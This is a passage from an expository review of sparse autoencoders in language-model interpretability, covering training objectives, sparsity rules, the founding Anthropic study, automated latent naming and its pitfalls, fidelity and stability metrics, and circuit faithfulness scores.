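Better encoder weights would not solve this. The French latent should be 1 on French, on French with code and on French recipes. These three points lie in a plane but not on one line, so a linear function plus a constant that equals 1 at all three must equal 1 everywhere in that plane, including on plain code. An algorithm that revises its estimates over several steps could find the correct values, but a standard SAE encoder computes them all in one step.

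Atoms can overlap less in high-dimensional spaces, but the guarantee is still weak. With $N$ atoms in $m$ dimensions, the coherence is at least $\sqrt{(N-m)/(m(N-1))}$. For 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, the sizes in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, this minimum is about 0.041. Even with the best possible arrangement of atoms, the condition covers at most 12 active features. In a real dictionary, one pair of atoms with a dot product of 1/3 or more reduces the guarantee to a single active feature, and Bricken and colleagues found tight clusters of similar atoms.

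The guarantee is so weak because it covers every possible combination of features, including some that may never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, compared this worst case with a typical one. Suppose a decoder estimates each of $k$ active features, out of $m$ in total, with a single dot product. The number of dimensions it needs grows roughly as $k^2 \log m$ if it must work for every combination, but only as about $k \log m$ if it must work with high probability for any given combination. The second result assumes randomly drawn directions, an assumption that clustered atoms don't fit well.

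### Training the encoder and the decoder

An SAE has to learn the atoms while it estimates the strengths. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d ,$$

where the columns of $W_d$ are the atoms and the two $b$ vectors are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

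averaged over many activations. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term, the L1 penalty, rewards small latents and drives most of them to zero. It replaces a direct count of the active latents, which is much harder to minimise. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives a justification for this replacement when the atoms are known: under the same coherence condition, the decomposition with the fewest atoms is also the one with the smallest L1 total.

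Bricken and colleagues ran their language model on 40 million passages, saved its MLP activations at 250 tokens in each, and shuffled them. They then trained the SAE on about 8 billion of these vectors, in batches of 8,192, while the language model stayed fixed. The vectors had no labels, so researchers name each dictionary entry after training by looking at what it does.

Training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the latents, so the researchers fixed every atom's length at 1. Some latents also stopped activating on any input, which wasted dictionary entries. The researchers reset these dead entries four times during training, pointing them towards activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

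Older methods for learning dictionaries find each atom's strength by repeated calculation, which can be more accurate. Bricken and colleagues tried several and chose the SAE for two reasons. It works on billions of vectors, and the older methods might recover features that the language model cannot access. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so it should read features about as well as one. Vompa disagrees with the second reason, arguing that transformers can in principle carry out such repeated calculations across their layers, so a model might use features that no one-step encoder can read. Evidence from trained models would be needed to show that transformers actually do this. Vompa proposes an encoder that refines its estimate several times.

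### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty makes latents underestimate the strengths of features. Suppose a feature is present with strength $s$ and its atom is perpendicular to all the others. The best latent $z$ minimises $(s-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Every active latent is therefore too small by $\lambda/2$, and features weaker than $\lambda/2$ are lost.

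The penalty can also change which atoms the SAE learns. If two perpendicular features often occur together at strength 1, separate atoms give an L1 total of 2. A single atom pointing halfway between them has a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and reconstructs the pair equally well. The penalty therefore favours one atom for "French recipe" over separate atoms for French and recipes. Bricken and colleagues found many latents for a single word in a particular context, such as "the" in physics. They suspected that the penalty might be favouring sparsity too strongly, but also thought the model itself might represent some of these combinations, because a separate unit allows sharper predictions.

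A *TopK* SAE drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced *JumpReLU* for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. The table compares the three rules on two tokens, assuming three perpendicular atoms.

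| Rule | True strengths 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 | True strengths 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, λ = 0.2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | All strengths are too low |
| TopK, k = 2 | 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0 | Simple and complicated tokens get the same number of latents |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.2 | 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | Strengths below the threshold vanish, and latents jump when they cross it |

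JumpReLU looks best here, but it is harder to train. A tiny change in the threshold usually doesn't change the output, so ordinary gradient descent can't adjust the threshold, and training needs an approximate gradient. With all three rules, the researcher also has to choose the sparsity, through $\lambda$, $k$ or the weight of a penalty on the number of active latents.

### The founding study

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer language model so they could check both when each atom's latent was active and how the atom affected the output. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 entries. They excluded 168 entries that were never active on 100 million tokens and another 292 active on fewer than one token in a million.

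Their most detailed example is a latent for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic's share was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5, so the name fits strong activations very well but weak ones rather poorly. The latent was also inactive on some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-" in several examples, where another Arabic latent was active instead. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with a separate score for Arabic script.

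The atom's effect on the model's output supported the same name. It raised the probability of Arabic characters and of the partial characters that tokenisation produces. When the researchers removed the atom's contribution on Arabic text, the model predicted the Arabic tokens less well. This is stronger evidence than the activating examples alone, because the SAE is trained without the weights that turn MLP activations into predictions. If the SAE had picked up a pattern in the text that the model does not use, there would be no reason to expect the atom's effect on the output to match its activating examples.

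No single neuron matched the latent. The atom had coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues found similar results for DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew, but they had chosen all four features because they were easy to check by computer.

To test more typical entries, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The scale went up to 14 and covered his confidence, the consistency of the examples, the effects on the output and how specific the explanation was. The samples came from the whole range of activation, which avoids the earlier mistake of looking only at the strongest examples. The median rating was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, for which he usually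 couldn't form a hypothesis. This result depends on one rater, who was also an author.

The team then had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation for each unit and use it to predict the unit's activation on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for atoms than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to predict which tokens a unit would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for atoms and 58% for neurons, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

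One control makes the activation scores much weaker evidence about the model. The researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. This SAE had a higher median automated activation score than the SAE for the trained model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file", which made them very easy to explain and predict. Human ratings and the predictions about output still favoured the trained model. An easily explained latent may therefore reflect only the text, and researchers need to test its effect on the output to show that it reflects something the model learned.

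Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the MLP layer the dictionary covered. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's improvement to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 entries and the same penalty, kept 94.5%. They regarded such percentages as overestimates because the baseline is a model with its MLP layer removed. They also expected a long tail of rare features, each adding less than the one before.

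Finally, they trained a second language model with the same architecture and data but a different random start, and a new dictionary for it. For each latent in the original dictionary, they found the most correlated latent in the new one across 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, and the Arabic latent's was 0.91. Matching neurons the same way gave only 0.46. This is good evidence that latents are easier to find again than neurons. But Bricken and colleagues called it the most minimal form of universality, since only the random start and the sampled tokens differed. The test also changed the model and the dictionary at once, so a poor match could come from either.

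They also had reservations about the method itself. They had no measure of success that they trusted more than human judgement. Strong activations fitted the explanations better than weak ones, possibly because some atoms lie at a slight angle to the features they should represent. Larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer features and splitting existing ones, so it was unclear whether there is a correct number of features.

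### Evidence from deeper models

A one-layer model might be unusually easy to decompose. At about the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two multilayer models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. GPT-4 wrote explanations of the latents and of the directions they were compared with, and GPT-3.5 used the explanations to predict activations. The latents scored higher on average than residual coordinates, random directions and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. Residual coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as one would expect without a privileged basis.

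The advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the last layer. Features in later layers may be more complicated, or they may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the automatic procedure did not use. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five entries for one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the entries affect the model's behaviour. In sentences where Alice gives a snack to Bob, they changed the activations towards those for a sentence with a different recipient. They had to change fewer dictionary entries than PCA directions to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the other sentence. But the SAEs lost a lot of information. When they replaced one layer's activations in the smaller model with the reconstruction, the model's perplexity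 (roughly the number of tokens among which its prediction is split) rose from 25 to 40. On MLP layers, many entries were dead, sometimes leaving fewer live entries than neurons.

As the researchers varied the sparsity penalty, reconstruction got worse smoothly, with no sudden drop. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition, though they thought confirming it would take many more experiments.

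Researchers then tested the method on commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million entries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry was for the Golden Gate Bridge, and holding its latent at a high value made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But about 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4 and found that reconstruction error fell predictably as dictionaries grew.

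Most researchers cannot train dictionaries of this size, but they can download smaller ones. Neel Nanda released two with his replication of the study by Bricken and colleagues. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 extends this to the Gemma 3 family. Llama Scope covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

### How an atom and its latent come apart

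Each entry has an atom $d_i$ and a row $w_i$ of the encoder matrix, which determines when the entry is active. Cunningham and colleagues made the two vectors equal in their residual-stream SAEs, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be about the same as the one that defines it, and partly to save memory. Setting $w_i$ equal to $d_i$ causes problems when two atoms are similar.

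Suppose one atom stands for letters and another for digits in base64 text, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. If the encoder uses these same vectors, a letter at $(1, 0)$ gives latents of 1 and 0.8, so the digit latent is wrongly active. If the encoder instead uses $w_1 = (1, -1.33)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1.67)$, a letter gives latents of 1 and 0, and a digit gives 0 and 1. Each encoder vector is now perpendicular to the other atom's direction, and the cosine similarity between $w_1$ and $d_1$ is only 0.6 (it would be 1 if they pointed the same way).

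Bricken and colleagues saw this in a real dictionary, where three entries for kinds of base64 text had similar atoms but less similar encoder vectors. In Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between an entry's encoder vector and its atom was only 0.5. He explained that the encoder has to avoid interference from similar features, whereas the decoder should approximate the feature's direction regardless of interference.

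An active latent therefore does not show how much of its atom is in the activation. In the example, adding $(0, -0.3)$ to a vector leaves its component along $d_1$ unchanged but raises the letter latent by 0.4. In a more extreme case, Nanda found that more than half of his dictionary entries were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that nearly all of these had almost the same encoder vector but different atoms. On one input, 95% of them were active together. They would look like one unit to anyone who studied their activating examples instead of their atoms.

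### What the method takes for granted

An SAE can only add atoms together, so it relies on features combining linearly. If the model stored "French recipe" as something other than French plus recipe, the SAE would need an extra atom for the combination or would leave an error. Elhage and colleagues thought linear storage was likely because a neuron in the next layer can read a linear feature in one step. They also constructed non-linear alternatives, which seemed generally inefficient for networks.

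Sparsity is also an assumption, and training an SAE successfully does not confirm it. The penalty produces mostly inactive latents whatever the data look like, as the dictionary for the shuffled model shows. Better evidence comes from the latents' effects on the model's output and from how much of the model's performance the reconstruction preserves.

Each entry also has one atom and one number, so the SAE represents every feature as an amount along a line. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that some features might need several dimensions, and that an SAE might keep splitting such a feature into more atoms as the dictionary grows.

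Javidnia disputes the last assumption, that a single dictionary suits every context. The 2022 toy models gave some reason to consider an alternative. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition. So a simpler method such as PCA might be enough on a sufficiently narrow range of text. Elhage and colleagues doubted that such local descriptions would serve their main goal of making claims about a model's safety that hold on all inputs. That goal is a good reason to want a single dictionary, but it does not show that one exists.

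## How well do the names fit when they are tested?

Large dictionaries have too many entries for people to name by hand, so researchers now mostly use automated tests like the one Cunningham and colleagues ran. One language model, the explainer, names a unit from text that activates it, and a second, the scorer, uses only that name to predict the unit's activations on new text.

### How a name gets its score

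Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of this procedure. For each latent they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, for a short description. They then assembled 100 test passages, 50 that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not. A second GPT-4o-mini read the description and predicted whether each passage activated the latent. If $y_m$ is 1 when passage $m$ really does so and $\hat{y}_m$ is the prediction, the score is the share of correct predictions:

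$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m].$$

Guessing gives a score of 0.5. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the same formula for SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Studies differ in the evidence they give the explainer. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, gave it ten activating passages and ten random ones for each latent.

Predicting whole passages in this way is called *detection* scoring. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo and colleagues also used *fuzzing*, in which the scorer sees a passage with individual tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In *simulation*, an older method, the scorer predicts the size of the activation on every token. Since an SAE latent is zero on most tokens, simulation is mostly a matter of finding the non-zero ones, and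 fuzzing scores correlate best with simulation scores.

A name can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a latent is active on the word "the" in physics texts, and the explainer names it "the word *the*". The scorer will do well on fuzzing, because the marked tokens match the name. It will do badly on detection, because nearly every English passage contains "the" and few are about physics. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommended using both tests.

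The choice of score can also affect which SAE looks better. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) evaluates Matryoshka SAEs, whose training requires the first part of the dictionary to work both on its own and with the rest. The mean correlation score rose from 0.57 in the outermost part of the dictionary to 0.74 in the innermost. However, these SAEs slightly underperformed on fuzzing.

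### High precision and low recall

Suppose a collection has 100,000 passages, 1,000 of them in French, and a researcher names a latent "French text" after seeing where it is active:

| | French | Not French | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Latent inactive | 903 | 98,997 | 99,900 |

As a detector of French, the latent has a *precision* of 97%, the share of its activations that are on French. Its *recall*, the share of French passages that it detects, is only 9.7%. (Some papers apply the two terms to the scorer's predictions instead, which swaps them. The name predicts activity on 1,000 passages and is right about 97 of them, but it covers 97% of the real activations.)

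The detection score hardly reflects the low recall. The scorer correctly classifies 48 or 49 of the 50 activating test passages. It also correctly classifies nearly all of the 50 random inactive passages, because fewer than 1% of inactive passages are French, so the score is 98%. If the researchers drew the inactive passages from French text instead, the scorer would get all 50 wrong and the score would fall to about 49%. A high score on random text therefore supports the claim that the text is French when the latent is active, but not that the latent is active when the text is French.

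Real latents show the same pattern. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared latents with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts label words and phrases with basic units of meaning, such as "bacteria" or "morning". For each of 2,135 meanings, they searched all layers of a model for the latent that matched it best. In Gemma 2 2B, these best matches had an average precision of 0.69 and an average recall of 0.23. Average recall was about 0.27 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A single latent recovered a meaning almost completely in only about 1% of cases.

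Combining entries raised recall in Gemma 2 2B to 0.99 at the same precision, using an average of 62 entries per meaning. Hu and colleagues took this as evidence that models build human concepts out of finer pieces. But their search kept only candidates for which at least half of the activating words and phrases had the right label, and then added whichever one improved the match most. Given enough narrow entries, such a search can assemble almost any category. Their finding that matches spread over more layers did not score higher doesn't address this problem, but running the search on arbitrary categories of the same sizes would.

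### Scores for neurons and latents

Automated naming started with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to simulate the neuron's activations, and the explanation was scored by how well the simulated activations correlated with the real ones. Most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more.

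A neuron's description can score low because the explainer is weak as well as because the neuron is hard to describe. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce (2024) trained models to describe and simulate neurons. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, they generated several candidate descriptions and kept the one that scored best. They considered the results about as good as descriptions by human experts. They compared ways of describing neurons, so their work doesn't show whether neurons are better or worse units than latents. But it does mean that the poor results of 2023 aren't a limit on how well neurons can be named.

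Paulo and colleagues compared latents with neurons directly and found latents much easier to interpret. This held even when they kept only the largest neuron activations on each token, so the gap wasn't only because neurons are active more often. The result also agrees with the human ratings by Bricken and colleagues. Latents have a clear advantage on tests of what activates a unit, although most of these tests provide little information about recall.

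### Names based on the output

All the scores so far test what activates a unit. One can also name it after what it does to the model's predictions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, derived both kinds of name from the weights, without running any text through the model. If $w_i$ is an entry's encoder vector, $d_i$ its atom, $e_t$ the vector with which the model represents token $t$ at the input and $u_t$ the vector it uses to score $t$ at the output, they computed

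$$\text{input}_i(t) = w_i \cdot e_t, \qquad \text{output}_i(t) = \text{norm}(d_i) \cdot u_t ,$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation step. The first number estimates how strongly the token activates the latent, and the second estimates how much the atom promotes the token as the next prediction. For one entry in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the most promoted tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled".

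Liu and Deng counted an entry as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the entries in the two Gemma 2 models met these criteria on the output side. The exact share means little, because Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of one chosen layer. The pattern across layers is more informative because it changed little when they moved the thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no entries in the first layers had a clear output name, while more than half did in the last layer. Input names were common in early layers and very rare after the first third of the model.

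They tested the output names by setting a latent to zero on the text that activated it most and measuring the change in the score of its top token. For comparison, they removed an entry without a clear output name that was active at the same position and had a matching norm. The named entry had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 units, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other entry. (An increase of 0.7 roughly doubles an unlikely token's probability.)

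This is good evidence that the output names describe something the entries do, at least on the text where they are most active. An entry without an output name may still matter, for example by changing which earlier tokens the next attention block reads from without promoting any particular word. The results for Llama also suggest that many entries have a clear name on only one side, so if researchers use a single kind of name, their choice will affect which parts of the network they find easy to explain.

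### High scores for the wrong reasons

The choice of text can produce a name that seems convincing but is wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons and directions in Google's language model BERT. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but those from another dataset often shared a different, equally obvious one. A name based on questions from a website may therefore fail on encyclopedia articles, even if it perfectly predicts activations on more of those questions. Testing at all activation strengths won't reveal this problem if every test passage comes from the same source.

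In *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the latents received automated scores similar to those from trained models. This result, like the one Bricken and colleagues got with a shuffled model, means that an accurate name doesn't show that the model learned the feature. Even a random network turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find patterns in them.

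Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

1. In the *frozen decoder* version, the atoms keep their random initial directions, while the encoder learns normally.
2. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
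3. In the *frozen encoder* version, the encoder vectors stay random, while the activation threshold and the atoms can change.

For one type of SAE, the soft-frozen version had a mean interpretability score of 0.88, and the ordinary version had 0.90. Some of the soft-frozen version's latents had quite abstract names, such as one for words expressing kindness. Korznikov and colleagues reported similarly small gaps in tests of probing and editing, and concluded that current tests cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

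The comparison is weaker than the phrase "random baseline" suggests, because the soft-frozen atoms can still learn a great deal. An atom that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. If $r$ is that starting direction and $t$ is a perpendicular direction worth learning, the atom can become $0.8r + 0.6t$. This has a similarity of 0.6 with $t$, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, is not restricted at all.

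The stricter versions did worse. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The reconstruction from the ordinary JumpReLU SAEs explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version, 60% with a frozen encoder, and 58% with a frozen decoder. So training does improve SAEs, but the frozen decoder shows a gap in the tests. The interpretability score uses only the latent's activations, so an entry could score well even if its atom were a random direction.

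Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. Each 100-dimensional vector combined about 20 of these directions, and they gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, a similar method that fixes the number of active latents only on average, recovered three of the 3,200.

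These results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong atoms, but they may exaggerate how often this happens in practice. The artificial data had 20 active features in 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs in the main comparison used about 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions, which is about a third as crowded. Korznikov and colleagues argued that more realistic data would only make the task harder, because real features are correlated, but less crowding would make it easier.

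They described their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Some tests do distinguish trained SAEs from meaningless ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with two controls, an untrained SAE and random activations, using images in which people had labelled the concepts. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one measure, CKNNA, but scores based on matching latents to labelled concepts dropped sharply for both controls. That is encouraging, but the matching requires a list of concepts prepared in advance, and SAEs are attractive partly because they don't need one.

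Scores for individual latents also don't measure the quality of the dictionary as a whole. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out four requirements: each latent should represent one concept, each concept should have one latent, no concept should be missing, and no latent should be dead. Testing names one at a time checks only the first. A dictionary with ten identical latents for French and none for German could still get a perfect average score.

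### Fidelity and stability

Hu and colleagues proposed a comparison of neurons and dictionary atoms that doesn't depend on names. Their first measure, *fidelity*, is the share of variance that a set of units explains when it rebuilds the activations $m_i$ as $\hat{m}_i$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|m_i - \hat{m}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|m_i - \bar{m}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average activation. The second, *stability*, measures how well the units can be told apart. It has nothing to do with whether they return when an SAE is retrained. Hu and colleagues relaxed the coherence condition for unique decompositions, which real dictionaries seldom meet, and defined

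$$q^* = \sup\left\{q \;\middle|\; \mu_q < \frac{1}{2K_q - 1}\right\}.$$

Here a share $q$ of all pairs of units have a coherence of at most $\mu_q$, and a share $q$ of inputs activate at most $K_q$ units. A stability of 0.9 means roughly that the condition would hold without the most similar 10% of pairs and the 10% of inputs that activate the most units. The coherence uses a dot product rescaled to correct for a direction shared by most activations.

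In an earlier paper by the same group, *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), neurons in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 100% fidelity and 0.5% stability, while the latents of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope averaged 48.8% fidelity and 68.2% stability. Hu and colleagues then introduced the BiJumpReLU SAE, which keeps a latent if its activation is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. It had the best mean fidelity and stability in all eight combinations of model and dataset, two of which involved image generators. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text.

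| Dictionary | Fidelity (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 entries | 72.2 | 67.9 |
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK, 50 active latents | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| TopK, 20 active latents | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

According to the methods section, the neurons in the comparison are the hidden units of the MLP, and each neuron's direction is its column in the down-projection. The main text is easy to misread on this point because it describes neurons as the coordinate axes of the representation space, which suggests residual-stream coordinates. The MLP neurons have perfect fidelity by construction, because the MLP's output is exactly the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

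The low stability of neurons is also less informative than it looks. In models like Llama 3.1 8B, the activation function almost never outputs exactly zero, so nearly all of a layer's 14,336 neurons are active on every token. If they all count as active, the condition requires a coherence below 1/28,671, which almost no pair of directions would meet. A layer could fail this test even if every neuron had one clear meaning and only a little background activity.

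In the two TopK rows, reducing the number of active latents from 50 to 20 raises the stability from 39% to 85%. With 50 active latents, the condition requires a coherence below 1/99. A rough calculation suggests that about 37% of pairs of *random* directions in 2,304 dimensions would satisfy this, compared with about 78% for the condition with 20 active latents. The trained dictionaries score only slightly higher, so stability mostly reflects sparsity, and atoms that correspond to nothing in the model could score nearly as well. The measure therefore favours BiJumpReLU to the extent that it uses few latents per input. Its 99.8% stability also excludes about 50 million of the most similar pairs of atoms, any of which could void the guarantee.

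High fidelity with few latents would still be impressive if the SAE achieved it on new data, but these dictionaries are very large compared with their training sets. For Gemma 2 2B, Hu and colleagues trained about 221,000 entries on 300,000 vectors per layer, whereas Bricken and colleagues used billions of vectors for smaller dictionaries. For the HowNet comparison, Hu and colleagues used about 147,000 entries for 123,000 words and phrases. A dictionary of that size could store each training vector as its own atom, which would give perfect fidelity with one active latent per input. Memorisation would also fit the earlier paper's finding that fidelity was high only when the dictionary was large enough for its training set. The group's explanation is that more data contain more units. Scores on unseen text could distinguish between these two explanations. The comparison with Gemma Scope is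 also uneven, because Google DeepMind trained those SAEs on general text, while the others were trained on the kind of data used in the test.

Hu and colleagues checked whether stability goes along with clear meanings. For each SAE and layer, they sampled ten units and took up to ten inputs that activated each one. A language model found the largest group of these inputs that shared a specific meaning, and people verified the results. For the image generators, people found the groups themselves. Across 40 combinations of SAE, model and dataset, the average share of inputs in that group had a rank correlation of 0.71 with stability. This is some evidence that stability is related to meaning, but sparsity could produce much of the correlation. If a unit is active on only two or three inputs, only those few have to share a meaning for it to get a perfect score, and a unit active on a single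 input gets one automatically. All 40 combinations also used SAEs, so the correlation doesn't show that the neurons' stability of 0.5% makes them hard to name.

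## Which unit gives the smaller and more faithful account of a computation?

An accurate name for a unit does not show how much the model relies on that unit. Circuit researchers instead pick a task, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and look for the smallest set of units that accounts for the model's choice. If a hundred atoms account for the choice as well as a thousand neurons do, atoms give the shorter explanation, at least for that task.

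### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a graph. Each node is a unit at a particular token position, and each edge is the effect of one node on another. To test a circuit, researchers *ablate* nodes, which means overwriting their activations with values that carry no information specific to the input, usually each node's average over a dataset of similar inputs. They then measure how well the model still does the task. For a sentence beginning "The parents", a suitable measure $m$ is the logit (the raw score behind a token's probability) for "are" minus the logit for "is".

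Let $m(M)$ be the average of this measure for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ its average when every node is ablated. Let $m(C)$ be the average when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $m(M \setminus C)$ the average when everything except the circuit is intact. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

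A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is, confusingly, better.

A small example shows why researchers need both. Suppose three neurons have activations $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$, each equal to 1 on a sentence with a plural subject and averaging 0 over the dataset. The logit difference on this sentence is $4\min(1, n_1 + n_2) + n_3$, which is 5 for the intact model and 0 when all three neurons are ablated.

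| Circuit | Difference with only the circuit intact | Faithfulness | Difference with the circuit ablated | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ | 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| $n_1, n_3$ | 5 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| $n_1, n_2$ | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| $n_1, n_2, n_3$ | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit of $n_1$ and $n_3$ is perfectly faithful but omits $n_2$, which can fully replace $n_1$. The omission shows up only in the completeness score.

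Both scores can make a circuit look like a fuller explanation than it is. An ablated node keeps its average activation, which still carries what the sentences have in common. If a verb comes next in every sentence, the circuit doesn't have to explain how the model predicts a verb, only how it makes the verb singular or plural. The scores also compare averages, so a circuit that doubled the logit difference on half the sentences and removed it on the other half would have a faithfulness of 1.

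### Smaller circuits from atoms

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared circuits of SAE atoms with circuits of neurons. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, giving each SAE 64 times as many atoms as its input had dimensions. The task was subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. Some had a simple subject, such as "The parents", and others had another noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

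The researchers had to find the important nodes among very many candidates. They could measure a node's effect directly by running the model on one sentence of a pair, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and giving the node the activation it has on the other. The resulting change in $m$ is the node's effect. Repeating this for every node would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how fast $m$ changes when an activation changes slightly.

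A gradient at a single point can be misleading. Suppose $m = \max(0, v - 0.8)$ and the other sentence raises $v$ from 0 to 1, so $m$ rises by 0.2. The gradient is 0 at the start and 1 at the end, so multiplying it by the change in $v$ gives an estimated rise of 0 or 1, depending on which point is used. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over several points as $v$ goes from 0 to 1. With ten equal steps, only the last two points have a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 0.2, which is correct here.

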